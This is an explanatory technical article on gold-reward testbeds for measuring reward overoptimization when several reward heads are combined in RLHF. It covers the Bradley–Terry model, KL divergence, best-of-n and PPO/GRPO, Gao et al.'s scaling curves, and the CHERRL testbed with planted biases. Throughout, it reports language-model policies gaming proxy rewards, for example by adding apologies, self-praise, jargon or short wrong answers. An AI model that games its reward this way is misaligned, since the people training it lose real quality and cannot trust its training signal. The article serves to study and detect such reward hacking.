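# Gold-reward testbeds for measuring overoptimization of individual reward heads

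## What is a reward head, and what does a gold-reward testbed measure?

A gold-reward testbed is an experimental setup that measures how far a language model's training reward drifts from real quality during training. The experimenter trains the model on imperfect scoring functions and grades the same outputs with a better evaluator that is never part of the training reward. Developers increasingly combine several scores into one reward, and the model can then raise the total through whichever score is easiest to exploit.

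The set-up grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, an optimizer adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

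### Policies, reward models and heads

The policy is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a number. It usually learns from preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response that a judge preferred. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores $r$ to the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$:

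$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of 2 points, for instance, corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probability. Two reward models may therefore have different zero points, and anyone comparing their scores has to put them on a common scale first.

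The most common reward model design is a language model with a small linear layer on top that converts the network's final internal state into a score. This layer is called the head, and one network can have several. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a reward model of this kind, in which a frozen language model represents the text and a separately trained head scores each objective. More broadly, a reward head is any scoring output that feeds the training reward, including a separate reward model, a hand-written rule or a single rubric criterion.

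Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be correct, brief and pleasant in tone, and scores its responses with three reward heads, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The correctness head checks the final answer against a reference. The brevity head is a rule that gives longer responses lower scores. The tone head is a learned reward model that overrates apologies. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study of a reward model with a similar defect, which had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

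The optimizer needs one number, so the developer must also choose a combination rule. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the rule as a function $f$ that maps the $K$ head scores to a single reward:

$$R_f(x,y) = f\big(R_1(x,y), \ldots, R_K(x,y)\big)$$

The mean and the minimum are two simple choices of $f$. Here is how they would treat two responses to a mathematics question, with invented scores:

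| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Tone | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long worked solution, right answer, neutral tone | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Short apology, wrong guess | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.0 |

A sensible person would give the apology perhaps 0.5 for tone. That score would lower the apology's mean to 0.47, well below the worked solution's, so under the mean rule the tone head's error alone determines which response training favours.

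These are different-target heads, meaning that they measure different things. A developer can also train several reward models to estimate the same quantity, such as overall preference, and combine them. These same-target heads differ only in their errors, so disagreement among them is much easier to interpret.

### Overoptimization and the missing curve

Each head in the example, like their combination, is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward doesn't quite measure what the developer wants.

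We can observe this directly when a program can check the answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal-reasoning model through 476 training steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. This sample is small, and the drop is from 42 correct answers to 28. Comparing the model before and after the whole run gives much stronger evidence. Of 320 held-out questions, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. Meanwhile, the responses grew longer and became full of citations and legal jargon.

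*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, describes a similar case with five heads. An agent learned from a weighted sum of scores for correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and action validity. Around step 1302, its accuracy began to fall, while the behavioural scores kept rising and raised the total.

Most of what people want from an assistant can't be checked against an answer key, so the true objective is human judgement. Tracking it during training would require new human labels at many checkpoints, with many labels at each because the effects are small. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) likewise acknowledges that developers generally cannot query the gold reward at will and have to estimate it from a few calibration samples. During an ordinary training run, the developer mostly sees the proxy reward, which rises whether or not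 the responses are improving.

### A large model in place of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by treating the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses, as human annotators would. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising.

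Dense measurement is practical because the gold model replaces human labellers entirely, though it still takes computing time. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed roughly 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with proxy and gold models.

The gold model is deliberately much larger than its proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that human preferences in real RLHF are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture fully, and the size difference imitates this limitation. The proxies' errors therefore come from learning rather than from the experimenter adding them by hand.

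A gold evaluator is a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality. It may supply the labels used to train the proxies, as it did in 2022, but the policy never receives its scores as a reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) accordingly defines overoptimization as "measurable degradation under a stronger evaluation signal" and treats it as one tractable form of a broader problem.

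The testbed measures the proxy–gold gap, which is the difference between proxy and gold scores on the same responses once both are on a common scale. Gao and colleagues interpret this gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and so as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the proxy. "Actual" reward here means the gold model's score. If the gold model also scores apologies too highly, the gap will not reveal that error.

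### How optimizers apply pressure

A gap means little without some record of how hard the optimizer pushed. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Draw a response from the trained policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable that response has become since the start, and average over many such draws:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

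The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the initial policy apologizes in 10% of its responses, the trained policy apologizes in 50%, and nothing else has changed, the divergence is $0.5\ln 5 + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.37. Practitioners often say "KL distance", but as Lambert notes, it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, and this asymmetry is one reason.

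Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure without training the policy. The policy produces $n$ responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. There is no pressure at $n = 1$, but a large $n$ selects responses with extremely high proxy scores, which are likely to be overestimates. Divergence grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $n$, so the largest experiment that Gao and colleagues ran, with $n = 60{,}000$, reached only about 10 nats.

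Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself, in many small steps. The policy generates responses, the proxy scores them, and a second network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect at each token (a word or piece of a word). The advantage $A$ measures how much better the outcome was than the prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so, by maximizing

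$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once $\rho$ has moved past the clipping range in the favoured direction, the objective goes flat and the incentive to push further disappears. This limits each update. It does not limit the total, and over thousands of updates a policy can travel a long way from its start. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward.

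Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping and drops the value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its standing within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Because of the division, a small lead can produce the same advantages as a large one. Under the mean rule, the apologetic guess in the table beats the worked solution by only 0.03, but in a group of just those two, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a lead of 0.5. Real groups are larger, but the division still magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. A small error in one head can therefore determine which response an update favors if the differences in the other heads cancel out.

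### The flawed head and the lowest-scoring head

The "weakest component" of a combined reward can mean either the flawed head, whose errors are easiest to exploit, or the lowest-scoring head, which gives a particular response its lowest score and so sets the reward under a minimum rule.

In the table, tone is the flawed head throughout, but the lowest-scoring head is brevity for the worked solution and correctness for the apology. A head that errs by overrating responses will tend to have one of the higher scores. Whether a head is flawed depends on how it scores all the responses the policy might find, so the flawed head stays the same even when the lowest-scoring head changes from one response to the next.

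The two ideas are easy to confuse because of an argument that Coste and colleagues make about same-target heads. If one of several reward models overrates a response, averaging their scores leaves part of the error in the reward used to train the policy. Taking the minimum removes that error, provided that at least one other model does not overrate the response too. This argument depends on all the models estimating the same thing, so that a low score from one is evidence against a high score from another. A brevity score of 0.3 is no evidence about tone. Heads can also score a response too low. If a correctness checker fails to recognize a right answer in unusual notation and gives it 0, that head is both flawed and lowest-scoring.

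Sometimes no head is flawed and the fault lies in their sum. Li and colleagues asked a small language model for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. Trained on correctness alone, the model wrote 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. When trained on the sum of correctness and a brevity reward, which gave 1 point to any response under 200 tokens, it wrote 8 tokens and answered 1. The brevity head scored this response correctly, since it was short. But a right answer over the limit and a wrong answer under it both earn a total of exactly 1 point, and the short wrong answer is far easier to produce reliably.

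### Why one overall curve cannot identify the culprit

When a plot shows the combined proxy reward diverging from an overall gold score, it doesn't identify the cause. The tone head might score apologies too highly, the correctness head might have begun to accept wrong answers, or every head might be accurate while their sum gives brevity too much weight relative to correctness. The first problem calls for retraining the tone model, the second for fixing the checker, and the third for changing the combination rule.

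Adding the scores from several reward heads into one total hides how much each head contributed. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. For example, under equal weights, the score profiles [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] give the same reward. They trained a model on mathematics with heads for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score for format and length therefore rose from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. Tracing the gain to format and length required the separate scores.

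Even with separate proxy scores, a rising tone score may mean either that the policy has found the apology loophole or that the assistant has become more pleasant to talk to. Distinguishing between these requires a gold score specifically for tone on the same responses.

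## How is a testbed with several heads built?

An experimenter who wants a gold score for an individual head, such as tone, has to arrange for it before training starts. Many testbeds adapt the pipeline that Gao and colleagues built for a single proxy. Most of that pipeline also works for several heads, but putting the scores on a common scale takes much more care.

### The pipeline, step by step

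The experimenter first chooses a gold evaluator. Gao and colleagues took their 6-billion-parameter gold model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Their policies, most with 1.2 billion parameters, had been trained on human demonstrations collected for the same project. Their largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. In other testbeds, the proxy is relatively larger. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) pairs a 13-billion-parameter gold model with a 7-billion-parameter proxy.

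The next step is to label pairs of responses. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, the gold model scores both, and the response with the higher score is labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons and held out 10% to test the proxies. Their labels were deterministic, so a score difference of 0.01 produced the same label as a difference of 3. They had also tried drawing labels at random, but the results were noisier. If the heads measure different things, each pair needs a separate label for each learned head, because a correct but blunt response can win on correctness and lose on tone.

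The experimenter then trains each head on its labels. To make a head weak, the experimenter can shrink the model or withhold data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies of Gao and colleagues did little better than chance, regardless of their size. The choice between a smaller model and less data may not matter much, because Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization about equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss.

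The fourth step is to put all the scores on one scale. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. The proxies were also miscalibrated, because the all-or-nothing labels did not record how confident the gold model was. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted probabilities fitted the gold model's as closely as possible. They made all these adjustments after the experiments, which is harmless with a single proxy. Best-of-n sampling, for instance, picks the same response whatever the units.

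With several heads, the units are part of the combination rule, so the experimenter has to settle them before training. Suppose the scores of two heads both vary by about 1 point, but one head averages 5 and the other averages 0. The minimum is then almost always the second head's score, and the first head has no effect. The mean is sensitive to spread instead: a head whose scores vary by 3 points has six times the influence of one whose scores vary by half a point. The usual remedy is to convert the score $r_k$ of each head into

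$$z_k = \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that head's scores on a fixed set of reference responses. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used the responses of their starting policies to held-out prompts as this reference set.

MO-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that Li and colleagues study, standardizes each head within each group of responses:

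$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are computed from the group itself, so the unit changes from one group to the next. Suppose a group has four responses with brevity scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, and only the first is correct. The first response gets +1.73 for correctness and the last gets +1.73 for brevity, so a 0.01 lead in brevity counts as much as the only correct answer in the group. A fixed reference set avoids this, but how much brevity should count relative to correctness is still a value judgement, and using equal weights on $z$-scores is one way to make it.

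The policy then trains on the combined reward, while the experimenter records each head's score before it is combined with the others. Finally, the gold evaluator scores responses to prompts that the policy has not trained on. Wang, Du and colleagues kept 20,000 prompts for training reward models, 10,000 for training policies and 1,000 for evaluation, with no overlap. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 500 of the evaluation prompts, and all the reward models scored its answers.

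A usable curve has to be averaged over many prompts, because the scores for a single prompt don't form a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10 sampling, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and with best-of-30,000, an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is also fallible, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer.

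### Choices that determine what a result means

When all the heads predict the same target, the experimenter can study their errors in isolation and measure whether combining the heads cancels them. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained groups of three reward models on the same preferences. When the heads predict different targets, quality may also fall because accurate heads were given poor relative weights.

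A testbed whose heads have different targets therefore needs a gold evaluator for each head and an overall one. The per-head gold scores can show which head is wrong, but only the overall score can rank combination rules, because it also reflects bad trade-offs between heads. Li and colleagues likewise define multi-reward hacking as a fault of the combined reward, in which the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than some other policy that it ranks lower.

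The gold evaluator can take several forms. A learned reward model can score any text, but it may share errors with the proxies. An exact checker avoids this problem on tasks with a known answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that was trained on the average judgement of four language models and tested for accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved and then declined, while the average judgement kept rising.

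A panel of judges suits open-ended tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures exploitation as the share of criteria the policy has just learned to satisfy that a reference panel rejects. Counting only these criteria separates errors that training has exploited from credit the policy was already receiving. Experimenters can also combine gold reward models with judges. Wang, Du and colleagues averaged two gold reward models and checked the result with two judges from an unrelated model family, which agreed with it on about 86% of 444 pairs.

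Finally, the experimenter chooses whether to rely on a head's natural errors or plant a flaw in it. Natural errors are more realistic, but the experimenter has to discover them afterwards, often by reading responses and guessing which features the head rewarded. With a planted flaw, the experimenter knows what to look for, can use a simple program to count how often responses exploit it, and can vary its strength. However, a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than those in real reward models.

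### CHERRL and its planted biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed around planted flaws and named it CHERRL. It covers rubric-based training, in which a language model acts as a judge and scores each response against written criteria. One judge scores quality. A second judge, running on the same Qwen3.5-27B model, returns $b = 1$ if the response contains a chosen feature and $b = 0$ if it does not. The policy trains on

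$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments. The features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed output format. In one data set the word feature was a family of words around "empower", and in another it was a closing phrase along the lines of "feel free to ask". Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy with GRPO on an instruction-following data set and a healthcare data set, with one feature per run. This gave eight settings.

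They identified exploitation by requiring two signals together, the average gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the feature. They measured that share with separate text-matching rules. After smoothing both signals over five steps, they set the onset at the first step where each passed its threshold. Any single pair of thresholds would have been arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs, took the most frequent onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

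Six of the eight settings showed exploitation:

| Planted feature | Onset step, instruction following | Onset step, healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Blessing phrases | none observed | 68 (68–79) |
| Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |
| Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | none observed |

These dates show when a feature spread, not necessarily when quality fell. By construction, the gap equals $\alpha$ times the share of responses that earn the bonus, so it reaches the lowest threshold, 0.08, when 16% of responses earn the bonus. Evidence of harm has to come from benchmark scores and from the clean reward, which levelled off or fell in the typical exploited run.

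The benchmark results also show why a run without the flaw is needed. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark that also supplied the healthcare training data, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. With the self-praise bonus, it fell to 36.1. It scored 44.4 with the bonus for specific words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessing phrases, so both runs would look like modest successes without the clean run for comparison. On the instruction-following benchmark, all three exploited runs ended below the starting model.

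Self-praise took almost 400 steps longer to emerge than some other features. For each feature, Wang, Hao and colleagues compared the odds that good and poor responses contained it during the first 60 steps. Self-praise had the lowest ratios of good to poor, 0.53 and 0.57, and the latest onsets. Features with onsets by about step 120 had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. A plausible reason is that when a feature tends to accompany good answers, ordinary training on quality makes it more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. Raising $\alpha$ also led to earlier onsets. In the healthcare setting, increasing it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for specific words from step 133 to step 70. The format feature spread slowly at every strength. When asked outright, the policy could produce the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

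These explanations rest on one run per setting, with no reported repeats under other random seeds. The clean judge, which gives the reference score, is also not strictly a gold evaluator, because it is part of the training reward. If it has flaws, the policy can exploit them and the clean curve will still rise. Two of the researchers rescored responses from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small next to a bonus of 0.5. The instruction-following benchmark is a more independent check, because the policies did not train on it.

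The two settings without exploitation are weak evidence about the combination rule, because the policy may not have encountered the flaws often enough to learn to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that blessing phrases are so rare in instruction following, and rigid formats so rare in medical answers, that the policy hardly ever encountered the bonus. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a similar case with flawed mathematics judges. In one run, only 5 of 76,800 sampled responses used any of the loopholes under study, and no exploitation followed.

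### An earlier design in reverse

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, wrote a reward by hand from readable features and looked for a combination that would keep raising the score given by a gold model, StarlingRM-34B. They called this reverse reward engineering. They multiplied three features together: length (the number of words divided by 100), non-repetition (the share of three-word sequences that are unique) and relevance (the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the response).

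The final version treated two types of question differently. For open-ended questions it used all three features. For questions with a constrained answer it dropped the length incentive and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. Kim and Seo trained policies with PPO on two data sets and scored responses to 805 prompts every 500 steps. They then calculated rank correlations between proxy and gold scores, where 1 means that the two always put the checkpoints in the same order:

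| Proxy reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Final version, by question type | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and lowered it afterwards. Rewarding relevance alone failed similarly. Multiplying the features worked much better than either, presumably because a long response then gets a low reward if it is repetitive or off topic. When Kim and Seo added the features instead, responses grew from 165 to 199 tokens on average and a measure of instruction following fell from 34.9 to 31.4. The win rate in a preference benchmark barely changed (37.2% against 36.2%).

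This is an early demonstration that the combination rule can matter as much as the heads, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Training ran for at most 5,000 steps, so each correlation rests on about ten checkpoints. Kim and Seo also added features progressively, with a rising gold score as their stated goal, so they used the same gold model to design the reward and to evaluate it. They acknowledge that the gold model is not guaranteed to be accurate and that the results might differ for reasoning, coding or safety.

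### Controls for comparing rules

A fair comparison of two combination rules changes only the rule and keeps the heads, training prompts and starting policy the same. The heads should also be about equally accurate. Otherwise, a rule that happens to rely mostly on the most accurate head will appear to protect against overoptimization. Wang, Du and colleagues made their heads similarly accurate by giving their strongest base model only 3,000 training pairs.

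Equally accurate heads can differ in how easy they are to exploit. Kim and Seo's final reward identified the preferred response in only 59.5% of pairs on a standard test, against 70.6% for UltraRM-13B, a learned reward model. Yet it produced the policy with the higher win rate on AlpacaFarm, though not on Anthropic-HH. The experimenter also needs to train a policy on each head alone. These single-head runs show how exploitable each head is in practice and whether the policy can find a planted flaw within the length of the experiment. They also provide a baseline for the combination rule, which isn't worth its added complexity if it does worse than its best single head.

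Several seeds are necessary because discovering a loophole is partly luck. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* crosses four judges with two pools of problems and three seeds, for 24 core runs. It counts an exploitation event only when the rate of accepted wrong answers from a loophole is at least 5 percentage points above its step-0 value in two consecutive evaluations. Comparing against step 0 avoids counting a judge's initial errors as something the policy learned.

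The experimenter must also avoid using the gold evaluator for tuning. If the experimenter picks the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or the stopping point by looking at gold scores, training under each rule stops near its peak, and the overoptimization that the testbed was meant to measure disappears from the results. The experimenter should make these choices using a separate evaluator and separate prompts.

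*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, adds that a study should report its unit of analysis, its number of independent runs, its rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

### A specification with three heads and one planted flaw

Here is how an experimenter might turn the mathematics assistant with heads for correctness, brevity and tone into a testbed. The numbers are illustrative.

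| Score | Used in training | Used as gold |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Match between the final answer and a reference | The same check |
| Brevity | Rule based on word count | The same rule |
| Tone | Small reward model, plus a bonus for any apology | Large reward model that labelled the small model's training pairs |
| Overall | Mean or minimum of the three heads | Panel of judges from other model families |

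Correctness and brevity are exact by definition, so only the tone head's proxy score can diverge from its gold score. The experimenter uses 20,000 prompts to train the tone head, 10,000 to train the policies, 500 to choose settings and 1,000 for the final scores, with no overlap.

All heads are standardized on the starting policy's responses. If that policy answers 40% of questions correctly, the standard deviation of correctness is 0.49, so a right answer scores +1.22 and a wrong one −0.82, a difference of 2.04 units. The apology bonus of 1 unit is added after standardization. Under the mean rule, an apology adds 0.33 to the reward and a right answer adds 0.68, so the bonus is large enough to encourage apologies but too small to make up for a wrong answer by itself.

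Before training, the experimenter checks how often the starting policy apologizes. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so it can learn about apologies only from groups where some responses apologize and others don't. With groups of eight and an apology rate of 2%, about 15% of groups contain an apology. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% do, and the run might never expose the flaw. In that case it is better to choose a more common feature than to report that the rule was safe.

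The eight conditions are the mean, the minimum and the tone head alone, each with and without the bonus, plus the correctness and brevity heads, each alone. With three seeds per condition, that makes 24 runs. Every 10 steps, the experimenter records all proxy scores, the apology rate, the response length and the KL divergence, and stores the responses for the gold evaluators to score once all the settings are fixed. Exploitation begins when the apology rate has risen 5 percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. At the end, the experimenter removes the bonus and continues training for a while to see whether the apologies go away.

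The main result for each rule $f$ is the damage done by the flaw, which is the difference in overall gold score $G$ between the runs without the bonus and the runs with it, at the same KL divergence:

$$D_f = G_f^{\text{without}} - G_f^{\text{with}}$$

This figure should be reported with the gold scores. Suppose the mean rule reaches a gold score of 0.60 without the flaw and 0.35 with it, while the minimum rule reaches 0.30 and 0.25. The minimum rule loses 0.05 to the flaw and the mean rule loses 0.25, but the mean rule still produces the better assistant.

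## How is optimization pressure measured, and what does a KL curve show?

Experimenters compare combination rules at equal KL divergence from the starting policy rather than at equal numbers of training steps, because a policy may move much further in one step under one rule than under another. The distance depends on the learning rate, the spread of the rewards and how consistently they favour the same kind of response. Under the minimum rule, for instance, a better tone score doesn't raise the reward while brevity is the lowest score, so the policy may change very little over many updates. A KL curve plots the gold score against KL divergence from the starting policy, usually with the proxy score alongside.

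### Computing the divergence

For best-of-n sampling there is a formula. Imagine ranking all the starting policy's possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share that score below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so selection makes a response at position $u$ more probable by that factor. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the selected responses gives

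$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 256$ this is 5.545 − 0.996, or about 4.5 nats. Doubling $n$ to 512 adds only about 0.7 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two draws give the same response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which earns more reward. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.5 nats at $n = 256$ and keeps growing with $n$. The formula can also overstate the divergence for heads that return only a few distinct scores. If a checker accepts 40% of the starting policy's answers to a question, best-of-n sampling against that checker alone (with ties broken at random) can at most discard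 the answers it rejects, so the divergence on that question is at most log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats.

The formula is accurate when every response is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a starting probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. At $n = 256$, a $\delta$ of one in a million keeps the error below 0.14 nats. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition easily, but one-word answers often don't.

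A single pool of $N$ responses is enough to estimate the whole best-of-n curve, without fresh draws for each value of $n$. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of these experiments, describes an estimator that averages over every subset of $n$ responses from the pool. The response ranked $i$-th from the bottom by proxy score has the highest proxy score in a fraction $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$ of those subsets, and the estimator weights its gold score by that fraction.

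A trained policy has no such formula, so the experimenter must estimate the divergence from sampled responses. The standard estimate averages log probability ratios, which vary widely and are sometimes negative, although the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes averaging over the possible next tokens at each position, which introduces no bias and is never noisier than the standard estimate.

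The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens. A shift of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens but 2.5 over 50. If one of the heads rewards brevity, responses may shorten during training, so it matters whether the axis shows nats per response or per token.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple equations describe the gold score well if the horizontal axis is the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With $R$ as the gain in gold score since the start, the equations are

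$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values in the two equations, and their sizes are not comparable between them.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

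With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, where it is 1.25 above its starting value. By 25 nats it has fallen back to that starting value. In general, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. A caption in the 2022 paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

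$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $d^*$ is $e^{1.5}$, or 4.48. This puts the peak at about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. Because of the exponential, a small error in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.33 moves it to about 58 nats. A fit to the early part of a run is therefore an unreliable way to predict where the gold score will start to fall.

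The best-of-n equation has better evidence than the reinforcement-learning equation. Gao and colleagues proposed it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the result well when they later tested it at $n = 60{,}000$. They chose the reinforcement-learning equation by trying several and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. It can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The general shape also has some theoretical support. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that, under certain conditions, expected true reward has at most one peak as best-of-n pressure increases.

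### What α and β mean

In the best-of-n equation, $\alpha$ is the initial slope, or how quickly the gold score improves before the proxy's errors matter much. In the other equation, $\alpha$ is the gain at a divergence of 1 nat, since log 1 is zero. In both, $\beta$ determines how strongly the gains diminish and then reverse.

Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to two ways in which a proxy can fail. One is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for high $X$ and partly for lucky $Z$, and the expected gold gain is only a fraction

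$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of the proxy gain. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent improvement is real. They read the shortfall of $\alpha$ relative to the proxy's own slope as a measure of this effect.

Noise of that kind cannot make the gold score fall, because half of a growing number still grows. The gold score can fall only if the relation between proxy and gold changes as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training examples, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to failures like this.

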